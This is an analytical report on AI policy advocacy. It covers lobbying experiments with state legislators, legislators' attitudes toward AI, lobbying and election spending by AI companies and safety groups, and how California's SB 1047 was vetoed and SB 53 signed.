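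The veterans experiment also tested a second messenger, a staffer for the legislature's Veterans' Caucus, whose members take an interest in veterans' affairs. The experiment randomly assigned 24 legislators to the citizen advocate and 29 to the staffer. Each messenger was to brief each of his legislators on four of the 16 bills, using the same information. The advocate, a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who attended caucus meetings, was already familiar to the legislators, and he met with 22 of his 24. Yet legislators cosponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills he was assigned to brief them on, compared with 26.7 per cent of those assigned to the staffer and 16.3 per cent when neither messenger was assigned.

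The staffer's lead of 10.4 points over the control group shrinks to 4.0 after adjustment because, by chance, a disproportionate share of the staffer's briefings concerned two bills that were popular anyway. Suppose 40 per cent of legislators cosponsor a popular bill and 10 per cent cosponsor an unpopular one, whether or not anyone briefs them. If the popular bill makes up half of the briefed cases but only a quarter of the control cases, 25 per cent of briefed legislators will cosponsor, compared with 17.5 per cent of the control group. The briefings will appear to have added 7.5 points.

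The researchers corrected for this with a regression that gives every bill its own baseline. In simplified form:

**support = bill's baseline + β × (assigned to staffer) + γ × (assigned to advocate) + error**

Comparing legislators on the same bill gives an adjusted estimate of 4.0 points for the staffer's effect, with a standard error of 3.1 and a confidence interval from about −2 to +10. The adjusted gap between the staffer's effect and the advocate's is 5.2 points. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the gap has a standard error of about 3.7, so chance could explain it too. Camp and colleagues say that the information was influential when the staffer provided it, which is a firmer conclusion than the adjusted figures support.

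An earlier experiment in the same legislature makes the conclusion more plausible. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) reports that a caucus staffer offered one-to-one briefings to 76 legislators and met 74 of them. Each legislator was assigned briefings on four of 16 veterans' bills, again chosen at random, which gave 304 briefed and 912 unbriefed combinations of legislator and bill. Briefings made legislators 60 per cent more likely to support a bill, an increase that Camp and colleagues put at about five percentage points in cosponsorship.

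One of the bills had drafting flaws, and the staffer's briefing on it was critical. Legislators who received that briefing became less likely to cosponsor or vote for the bill. They seem to have responded to the content of the briefings, since attention alone from a friendly staffer would have raised support for every bill.

The evidence on staff credibility comes from very few people. In a conversation published by the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, Zelizer says he held the earlier meetings himself. Camp and colleagues write that they used the same staffer a year later, so the messenger who outperformed the advocate was apparently one of the researchers. Legislators may have responded to his position, his manner or his preparation, and comparing two people cannot show which of these mattered.

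His position was also unusually neutral. In the earlier experiment, he told legislators that the caucus had endorsed none of the bills. Some fellowships place AI specialists in legislative offices, and colleagues might not trust a fellow as much if they knew the fellow's funders favoured a bill.

### Dinners, phone calls and colleagues

The setting of a conversation can matter as well as the speaker. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Grose and others (2022) in which lobbyists approached legislative staff about an education item in the budget. Lobbying staffers over dinner raised legislators' public support for the item by 12 percentage points, while lobbying them in the capitol building did not change legislators' positions. A dinner allows more time and fewer interruptions, and it may create a sense of obligation, so the result does not prove that friendship caused the change.

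Camp and colleagues also cite Yan (2020), who found that a phone call from an interest group's employee made state legislators no more likely to support the group's bill. Yan found some evidence that calls from constituents did persuade them. A legislator can learn from a constituent's call, but not from an opinion poll, that a particular voter cares enough to phone. Legislators may also not read polls. Kalla (2018), in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, concluded from a field experiment that most state legislators do not care about learning public opinion. AI safety groups should therefore not assume that showing legislators favourable polling will affect them much.

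Legislators also learn from one another through cue-taking, in which a legislator who lacks time to study a bill adopts the position of a colleague who seems better informed. Zelizer found that cues from close peers determined a far larger share of positions than earlier studies had suggested. A cue and a briefing together also raised support by more than the sum of their separate effects. An advocate who convinces one well-regarded member may therefore influence several others without ever meeting them.

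When legislators take cues from colleagues, an experiment can understate the effect of a briefing. Suppose a briefing raises a legislator's chance of cosponsoring a bill from 10 to 16 per cent. Half of the unbriefed legislators then hear about the bill from a briefed colleague, which raises their chance to 13 per cent. The unbriefed group now averages 11.5 per cent, so the measured gain is 4.5 points when the true gain is 6. The measured gain also excludes the increase among the unbriefed legislators.

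Legislators take a cue from the party of a bill's author, apart from the author's ideology. Zelizer found that among legislators equally distant in ideology from the author, those in the other party supported the bill less. He then tested the effect of having caucus members discuss bills as a group. Discussion raised support most among legislators from the other party, and almost closed this gap.

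One-to-one briefings also polarised the chamber further, because they convinced legislators who were already inclined to support a bill but not those who were unlikely to. For an AI bill whose author comes from one party, this is a reason to arrange discussions between members of both parties as well as private briefings. But the partisan penalty may be harder to remove when a bill regulates powerful companies than when it helps veterans.

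### What legislators thought about AI

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports an online survey of state legislators. In December 2021 the researchers invited 7,355 legislators to take it, and 129 offices in 44 states responded, a rate of just under 2 per cent. Republicans made up 65 per cent of the respondents but 54 per cent of all state legislators.

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
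|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support legislation on privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation of AI | 67% | 38% |
| Prefer less formal government oversight | 33% | 53% |
| Risks of personalised recommendations outweigh benefits | 53% | 48% |
| Risks of police use of AI outweigh benefits | 51% | 18% |
| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh benefits | 65% | 29% |

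Across both parties, 65 per cent of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI at once than to wait. Only 45 per cent said they would back a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, although this was the second most popular idea, after privacy legislation. The question did not specify who would check the assessments or what the penalties for violations would be, which are the details companies and campaigners bargain over.

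The sample contains about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so sampling error alone could shift a gap between the parties by up to 18 percentage points in either direction. The differences over formal regulation, policing and weapons are too wide to dismiss as sampling error. The parties appear to agree about social and ethical risks, but a sample this small could hide a moderate disagreement. The legislators who responded are also probably more interested in AI than the many who ignored the email.

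Jacobson and colleagues also asked whom legislators would listen to on AI. Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did. On ethical and social questions, members of both parties ranked academics and think tanks second on average among seven kinds of source. A university researcher's endorsement may therefore help a bill that needs votes from both parties, if legislators behave as they say they do.

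### Witnesses and votes on four state AI laws

The same researchers compared the survey with the legislative record of four AI laws that three states enacted between 2019 and 2022. Idaho's law concerned software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The original bill required proof that such tools were free from bias. When some members denied that racial bias was a problem, the bill's Republican author shifted his argument to transparency and dropped the requirement. The legislature then voted unanimously to give the public access to documents about the tools. As with the audit duty in SB 53, lawmakers dropped a requirement to test the product but kept a requirement to disclose information.

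Regulation can also serve a company's commercial interests. The American Bail Coalition, a trade association of bail insurers, was central to drafting and amending the Idaho bill. Its members would have lost business if courts had used the software to release more defendants without bail. AI safety advocates may find similar allies in industries that AI threatens, although these allies may lose interest once a bill protects their business.

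In Illinois, members of both parties supported a 2019 law requiring employers to tell job applicants that AI would analyse their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity. A small group of Republicans voted against it, although it had no enforcement provisions.

Two Colorado laws allow a closer comparison of witnesses. In 2021, ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed a bill on insurers' use of AI or asked for radical changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, no academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. In 2022, six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition in schools and police forces, only two witnesses opposed it, and the Republican vote split.

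The academics may not deserve the credit, because the two bills also differed in other ways. The 2021 law would have applied to insurers, and they campaigned together. In 2022 the police were divided, and Clearview AI, the company that opposed the bill, had little lobbying experience. Academics may also be more willing to testify for bills that already have support in both parties.

Jacobson and colleagues observed a tactic they call "subsystem shopping", in which advocates place a new issue in whichever established policy field offers the most favourable politics. Advocates in Colorado did this when they linked schools with policing. The researchers examined only bills that became law, so they cannot tell how often the tactic fails. They also argue that opportunities for bipartisan agreement have narrowed since 2022, as AI companies coordinated their lobbying and legislators turned to stronger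 rules.

### Whether the public leads Congress

Some advocates campaign in public, hoping that politicians will follow. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether politicians do, using data from 2017 to 2019. He collected 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag "#AI", 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 New York Times articles. He sorted them by whether they discussed innovation, ethics or international competition, and used time-series models to see which groups' attention moved together.

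When public tweeting rose by one standard deviation, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more tweets on AI that week, a 22 per cent rise from their baseline of 6.7. The corresponding rise was 0.46 tweets for innovation, which was statistically significant, and 0.26 for ethics, which was not. Schiff concludes that the public influences Congress on AI's economic side but has no special role on ethics. But the reported p-values imply a standard error of about 0.2 for each figure, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

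The share of Congress's tweets on AI that discussed ethics grew from almost nothing to about half over the three years. Among the public's tweets, it rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8 per cent, so members of Congress probably got their interest in ethics elsewhere, perhaps from experts or the press. However, people who use the hashtag "#AI" are not typical of the public, and a single news event can lead both them and politicians to post in the same week. Schiff warns against treating the results as proof of causation.

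### From veterans' bills to AI bills

The legislature where Zelizer worked was short of information about veterans. None of its 579 registered lobbyists represented a veterans' group, and it had closed its joint committee on veterans' affairs. In the following assembly, the share of veterans' bills that the median House member cosponsored fell from 12.5 to 4.7 per cent. A briefing gave members facts they could not easily get elsewhere. Legislators considering SB 53, by contrast, received competing accounts of the bill from dozens of organisations. Another briefing would probably change fewer positions there, unless it came from someone legislators trusted to sort through the claims.

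Briefings may matter more on AI because it is more technical than most veterans' policy. A member who doesn't understand what 10^26 operations means cannot judge whether a company's objection to the threshold is reasonable. Someone who can explain the threshold clearly and admit its weaknesses offers help that few legislative offices can provide for themselves. None of the experiments tested whether this makes briefings more effective.

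Timing also limits the comparison. Camp and colleagues studied proposals whose content was largely settled, and they note that lobbyists may have more influence when legislators draft a bill or amend it in committee. A lobbyist who wins no cosponsors may still have persuaded a committee chair to change a clause. Legislators decided what would happen to SB 53's audit duty during this drafting and amendment stage.

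The experiments give an AI campaign little reason to expect stories to gain more attention than expert information, or ethical arguments to gain more than arguments about competition. They give somewhat more reason to work through people legislators already regard as neutral, and to arrange longer conversations than a visit to the capitol allows. The case for long relationships is weaker, since the well-connected veterans' advocate had no measurable effect. A campaign that tests these methods should measure something closer to a decision than clicks, such as how many of the politicians it meets sign its public statement, which the British campaign group ControlAI records.

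An experiment on a contested AI bill would be hard to run well because a legislature has so few members. California's has 120. If researchers randomly assigned 60 of them to a briefing and about half of the other 60 supported the bill, the briefing would have to raise support by about 26 percentage points for researchers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Running the experiment in ten legislatures of that size, all considering similar bills, would reduce that figure to about eight points, still twice the staffer's adjusted effect.

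## Public records of funding, lobbying and election spending

Campaigns for AI bills can last years, and US law makes part of the spending on them public. Organisations that lobby the federal government report each quarter how much they spent, which issues they lobbied on and who did the lobbying. Political committees report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Charities and 501(c)(4) groups file public tax returns, usually long after the activity they cover, and some foundations list their grants. These records are good evidence of who takes part in AI policy, but much weaker evidence of who influences it.

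### Safety groups and their funders

Critics mention Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, more than any other funder. It gives away much of the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) says it has close ties to many AI executives, especially at Anthropic. One of its founders, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works for the company.

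The grants database of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, lists about $5.2 million in general support for the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, in 2022. The charity's sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, does the lobbying. The Secure AI Project, a sponsor of California's SB 53, also has ties to Open Philanthropy. According to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026), its leader, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years there, and its policy director also worked there. These careers show that the people know one another, but they don't establish that Coefficient Giving funds the Secure AI Project, which does not disclose its donors.

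Encode also sponsored SB 53. Its founder, Sneha Revanur, told Politico in 2023 that most of its funding came from the philanthropies of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The Examiner found in recent tax filings that grantmakers linked to Omidyar still support Encode.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, is one of the richest groups in AI safety. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A survey of AI safety funding based only on Coefficient Giving's grants would therefore miss it.

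Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman and the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), co-founded Public First, an election network that backs candidates who favour AI regulation. ARI also has its own political action committee, ARI PAC, which filed a report with the Federal Election Commission shortly before New York's June primary (ARI PAC, 2026).

Public First's other founder, the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart, also lobbies Congress. A federal *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists him among seven people who lobbied it on "uncontrolled superintelligence", export controls and funding for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. All seven are former members of Congress or former congressional staff.

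### Federal lobbying

Safety groups are a small part of AI lobbying. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) counts more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI issues in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Of the top 100 organisations on its list, 91 were companies or their trade groups. The count includes anyone whose disclosure mentions AI, self-driving vehicles or data centres, so a hospital association's lobbyist asking about medical software counts as much as a developer's lobbyist fighting an audit requirement.

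Lobbying spending has risen quickly among the companies most affected by frontier AI rules. Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These figures total $5.79 million, but *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an analysis by the watchdog group POGO, gives about $7.5 million for the same companies and quarter.

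Infobae attributes the gap to accounting. Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the federal lobbying law's. The difference in definitions makes Nvidia's figure hard to compare with the other two, but it doesn't explain how the same filings could produce two totals. POGO may have added the reports of outside lobbying firms, whose fees should already be in a company's own report.

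Companies and safety groups can be partly compared for the second quarter of 2026, using the lobbying law's definition and leaving out Nvidia.

| Organisation | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |
| Open Philanthropy Action Fund | $110,000, or possibly $220,000 |
| American Security Fund | $30,000 |

The company figures come from Quartz (2026). The $30,000 was reported by Allegiance Strategies (2026), the lobbying firm for American Security Fund, a nonprofit that works on AI safety and biosecurity. Legis1 (2026), which tracks federal lobbying, found two reports of $110,000 each for the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. Both list the same firm and the same four lobbyists, so one may duplicate the other. Neither lists an issue, so some of the money may be unrelated to AI.

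The table leaves out several main safety groups, for which only older or less certain figures exist. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported $230,000 in a filing for one quarter of 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* puts that group's 2025 total at about $420,000, but the entry is machine-compiled and the site's own check could not verify it. Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation* lists $90,000 across three filings.

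Safety groups together may spend between $500,000 and $1 million a quarter, though this is a guess from these scattered figures. OpenAI and Anthropic alone spent roughly three to six times as much. Anthropic accounts for more than half of the two companies' sum and publicly backed SB 53, so this ratio does not compare opponents with supporters. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads a safety nonprofit, nevertheless told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", although his own organisation, Alliance for Secure AI Action (2026), also files federal lobbying reports.

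The reports also don't reliably show what lobbyists discussed. American Security Fund's filing for spring 2026 still listed many bills from 2023, which had lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Someone probably copied the list from an earlier report. Even when a listed bill is current, the report doesn't show whether the lobbyist supported it, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out.

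### Two election networks

Leading the Future, a super PAC network that wants light federal rules in place of state AI laws, started in August 2025. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) traces the network's strategy to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake built up a very large fund, supported friendly candidates in both parties and campaigned against critics, which also warned others. Carson and Stewart set up Public First to oppose Leading the Future.

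| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Linked 501(c)(4) | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Named donors include | OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna; venture capitalists Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and Ron Conway | Anthropic; Anthropic researchers Jan Leike and Peter Lofgren; AI policy researcher Michael Cohen |
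| Raised, by its own account | $125 million by the end of 2025 | $80 million by the end of June 2026 |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Backed candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

The last two rows come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated report published after the November election. The fundraising totals need some caution because Leading the Future's main committee reported only $50.3 million in direct receipts to the FEC for 2025, according to HR NEWS. The rest may have gone to other parts of the network or been only promised.

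Greg Brockman later cancelled a second gift of $25 million after protests from OpenAI employees, and Conway said he would not give again. Hashim and Irwin (2026) found in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the super PAC reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026.

How much Anthropic gave to Public First is also unclear. *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) reported that the company gave $20 million in February 2026. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) attributes half of the $80 million to Anthropic, or $40 million, but an article reposted by Rep. Lieu's office still gives $20 million. Anthropic may have made a second gift, or one of the reports may be wrong.

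Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million on the condition that the group not use it to influence federal elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million of the money Public First Action had passed to its super PACs must therefore have come from other donors, whom the group refuses to name. Anthropic's gift could still help the campaigns indirectly, by paying for other work and freeing more of the other donations for elections.

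Guardrails Alliance, one of the smaller groups on the safety side, has support from technology workers. It raised $11.7 million and opposed some Democrats as well as Republicans. It spent more than $1 million against two candidates who both lost, the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez and the Montana Republican Aaron Flint, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

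Totals for "AI money" can hide the fact that donors oppose each other. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies and investors, including money from both Anthropic and Leading the Future's donors. A legislator who sees only the total might think the whole industry is campaigning against regulation.

### Authors of AI laws on the ballot

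Three people behind major state AI laws ran for the US House of Representatives in 2026, and Public First supported all of them. Scott Wiener, who authored SB 53, won in California, and Manny Rutinel won in Colorado. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law, lost the Democratic primary for a Manhattan district in June.

Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent $15 million to support him, according to NDTV Profit. Leicht, in *The Flood*, puts the support at $19 million without explaining what that includes. By either figure, the AI networks spent more for Bores than against him, but he lost. Leicht also notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, had been the presumptive nominee from the start. Leading the Future's adverts may have caused Bores's defeat, or he may have been likely to lose anyway. Polls from before and after the adverts could help show which,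 but they could not easily separate the effects of two simultaneous campaigns.

Wiener's victory is just as hard to attribute to Public First, which gave $3 million to a committee that supported him. He was already a well-known state senator running in San Francisco, a heavily Democratic city. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Rutinel made his work on AI regulation central to his campaign. But Democrats made gains across the country that night, even in South Carolina, so he might have won on another issue. The three results at least show that candidates who have written AI laws can still win elections.

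The defeat of Bores also hurt Leading the Future by mobilising safety donors and setting off the employee protests that preceded Brockman's withdrawal. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor, told Curi he began giving to candidates because he feared a rich and ruthless group would frighten politicians into silence.

### A coordinated network or a popular cause

Critics of the safety groups see a small, connected network that presents itself as a broad movement. The Examiner's evidence comes from three Republican-led states where Encode and the Secure AI Project promoted similar bills. In Nebraska, the two groups hired the same lobbying firm within days of each other in early January 2026, and a Republican introduced their preferred bill on 15 January. Together, the groups had spent nearly $50,000 there by mid-March. In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to Republican state representative Doug Fiefia's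 campaign days before he introduced a bill that both groups supported.

Encode replied that it is nonpartisan and works with policymakers in both parties. The Secure AI Project said that the public overwhelmingly supports guardrails on AI, and that this is probably why many elected officials approach the group first.

These accounts can both be true. The shared firm and similar bills are good evidence that the groups coordinated, as sponsoring organisations ordinarily do. The dates do not establish who had the idea for the Nebraska bill or whether its author would have acted without the groups. Many state legislatures begin their sessions in January, so lobbyists and bills tend to appear at the same time. The donation to Fiefia may have rewarded someone who already agreed with Encode. Process tracing might settle this if the first messages between the groups and each legislator survive.

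Public opinion partly supports the groups' answer. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's 2026 exit poll said that AI would do society more harm than good. That result does not show that they wanted a particular reporting duty, and HR NEWS notes that AI does not yet rank high among the issues that decide their votes. In Utah, Encode commissioned a poll that found broad support for the bill, then cited it in text messages urging voters to contact their representatives. What legislators heard from those voters therefore partly reflected Encode's campaign.

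Some criticism comes from people who want AI safety laws. Leicht argues that a few organisations control most of the political money for safety and have committed it to a single strategy of rejecting any federal bill that overrides state laws. When Representative Lori Trahan and a Republican colleague drafted a bill that would override state laws in exchange for new safety rules, ARI ran adverts against her. Leicht fears that the adverts will deter other legislators from such compromises. He liked the bill but concedes that it was unlikely to pass anyway.

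David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's. The suspicion is that Anthropic wants rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. SB 53 exempts developers below a revenue threshold from its heavier duties, which weakens the charge for that law but does not settle it for others.

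Kevin Wei and colleagues examined the wider problem in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), for which they interviewed 17 AI policy experts. The experts worried mainly that companies would secure no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some policy goals too heavily over others. They named these channels of influence most often:

| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it |
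|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information officials receive | 9 |
| Influence through social status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The study records the opinions of 17 experts, who cannot represent the whole field, and it does not measure how often companies succeeded. It still helps in judging the lobbying registers, which cover only part of the second channel. A company that persuades officials to think of AI mainly as a race with China may never need to ask them to oppose an audit bill. Safety groups can use several of these channels too, for example by paying for research that officials later read.

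### What the sums cannot measure

Leading the Future backed 41 winners and Public First backed 10, but Leading the Future often chose candidates who were already likely to win. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) describes the network's support for front-runners in Louisiana and Oklahoma. If 40 of the network's 48 candidates each had a 95 per cent chance of winning without help, and the other eight each had a 40 per cent chance, about 41 would be expected to win even if its adverts changed no votes. If Public First's 17 candidates each had an even chance, eight or nine would be expected to win, so ten would not be unusual.

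Donors who want to change results, by contrast, send money to close contests. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million in South Carolina supporting Darline Graham, a struggling Republican Senate candidate, and she lost. If many donors behave this way, high spending will be correlated with defeat even where it helps the candidate. Someone who studied only these races might conclude that the adverts had driven voters away.

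A super PAC may also influence legislators without spending anything. If a legislator drops an audit bill for fear of being targeted as Bores was, the FEC will have no payment to record. Federal lobbying reports also miss some influence. People generally count as lobbyists only if they make more than one lobbying contact for a client and spend at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over a three-month period. A famous researcher who calls a senator once will not appear in the reports. Most of the work of writing model bills, publishing research and speaking to journalists will not appear either. State lobbying is recorded only in separate state registers.

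Election spending can give funders access to politicians who still disagree with them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on adverts for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the main beneficiaries of the group's spending on House races, has called for federal guardrails on AI.

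Access probably helps most when a donor wants to stop something. Most federal bills need 60 votes in the Senate on top of the usual hurdles, so an opponent has many chances to weaken or block them. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman reminded safety advocates that they would need those 60 votes. His network faces the same obstacle, because the preemption it wants would also need an act of Congress.

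## California: a vetoed bill, a narrower law and the 2026 audit laws

Between 2024 and 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed one major AI safety bill, SB 1047, and signed three milder ones: SB 53, SB 813 and AB 1405. Senator Scott Wiener authored both SB 1047 and SB 53, and several of the same groups campaigned for them. Because the two bills had the same author and went to the same governor, it is easier to examine why one failed and the other became law.

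### How SB 1047 took shape

Senator Wiener published an outline in September 2023 and introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The New York Times traced the idea to "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, reports that the author's former girlfriend explained AI risk to Wiener at his office and heard months later that he was thinking hard about how to help. Neither account shows who wrote the bill's text.

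Three organisations sponsored the bill. The blogger guesses that one of them, the Center for AI Safety, supplied technical expertise. Economic Security Project Action, a progressive group whose California affiliate later sponsored SB 53, proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others who cannot afford to train large models. According to the blog, someone then made a deal to combine this proposal with the safety groups' proposals in one bill. The third sponsor, Encode Justice (now Encode), was a youth organisation founded by teenagers.

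*All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) describes how the bill changed considerably before the final vote. The original draft required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm, which a court might have read as close to a guarantee. The final bill required "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases. Legislators also removed criminal penalties for perjury, narrowed the Attorney General's power to act before any harm occurred, and replaced a planned regulatory division with a nine-member board.

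Good documentary evidence links Anthropic to some of these changes. In July 2024 it offered to support the bill if legislators dropped the new division and restricted enforcement before harm occurred. Both changes appeared in the August amendments, and Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The dates are consistent with Anthropic's influence, but other companies had raised similar objections, so Anthropic may have been one of several causes. Wiener also made changes for open-source developers, who release models that others can modify. The final bill covered a modified model only if the modification cost more than $10 million, and it required a shutdown capability only for models that the developer still controlled.

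### Supporters, opponents and the veto

The bill's supporters came from very different fields. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, backed it. Elon Musk's support helped counter the charge that the bill was hostile to technology. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed it, and Encode recruited more than 100 of the union's members. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who criticised the bill, objected that the actors knew little about catastrophic risk and would support anything that "hurts AI". His objection was fair with regard to the union's letter to Newsom, which seemed to be mainly about voice cloning and lost jobs, but a later letter from people in show business discussed existential risk.

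Google, Meta, OpenAI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several trade associations opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle risks to national security. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that developers would not build on open models that someone else might have to shut down. Two San Francisco Bay Area members of Congress, Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, also opposed the bill. Lofgren thought the science of AI safety was too immature to support the bill's requirements.

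Each side also claimed the public's support. Opponents released a poll with loaded wording. Supporters and opponents then agreed on a neutral question, and Californians who were asked it favoured the bill by 62 per cent to 25. The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also questioned basing a law's threshold on a model's cost and computing power instead of its actual risks.

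The blogger does not believe this explanation, since nobody in the debate had asked for small models to be regulated. He points instead to Newsom's wealthy allies, especially the investor Ron Conway, who gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and apparently lobbied against SB 1047. Conway had access to Newsom, who may have felt grateful to him, but that does not show that Conway changed the decision. Newsom had other reasons to hesitate, including Pelosi's opposition and the importance of AI companies to the state's economy.

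### The working group and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li and other experts would advise him on AI rules. The blogger expected little from this, partly because Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's start-up. The resulting Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published a draft report in March 2025 and a final one in June. Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The report recommended more disclosure by developers, third-party assessments, reporting of serious incidents and whistleblower protections, but took no position on any bill.

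Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025. Its early text kept only the least disputed parts of SB 1047, whistleblower protection and CalCompute. In July, after the final report, he added requirements to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo an annual third-party audit. Legislators later removed the audit requirement, which would have given the auditor access to any material reasonably needed and sent the results to the Attorney General.

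The Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety among the sponsors of SB 53. In August, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with the federal government. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, a few days before the final votes. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

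### OpenAI's subpoenas

While SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI sent subpoenas to several nonprofit groups as part of its litigation with Musk. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had brought one to his home in August. By his account, it demanded his private messages about SB 53, including those with legislators. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group, also reported receiving a broad demand for documents.

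Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had intervened in the lawsuit in support of Musk, and that OpenAI had reason to ask who was funding the group. Encode had backed Musk's attempt to block OpenAI's corporate restructuring, but it is less clear why a lawsuit about that restructuring required messages about a state transparency bill.

Calvin made the subpoena public only after Newsom had signed SB 53, so any public anger about it came too late to help the bill. The subpoenas may have taken up small groups' time, added to their legal fees or discouraged others from joining the campaign, but there is no public evidence that they changed a vote or a clause.

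### What SB 53 left out

| Provision | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above a compute threshold that cost over $100 million to train, and modified versions costing over $10 million | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Preventing harm | Reasonable care to avoid causing or enabling critical harm; safeguards before release | Developers must follow their own published frameworks |
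| Written plan | Safety protocol, published with redactions | Safety framework, published with redactions |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down models they control | No requirement |
| Third-party audit | Every year | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Required | Required |
| Providers of large computing clusters | Must check the identity of certain customers | No requirement |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees whose job includes assessing or handling severe risks |
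| Enforcement | Damages, court orders and, in limited cases, civil penalties | Fines of up to $1 million |
| CalCompute | Included | Included |

SB 53 does not protect companies from lawsuits. *SB 813* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a later bill, notes that California law already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. SB 1047 would have added a duty of care specific to frontier AI. The Attorney General could have enforced that duty, and courts might have considered it when deciding whether a developer had been careless.

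### Why Newsom signed one and not the other

SB 53's weaker provisions probably mattered more to Newsom than to legislators. The Senate approved the final texts of SB 1047, the stronger bill, by 29 votes to 9 and SB 53 by 29 to 8, so the concessions do not seem to have won many votes there.

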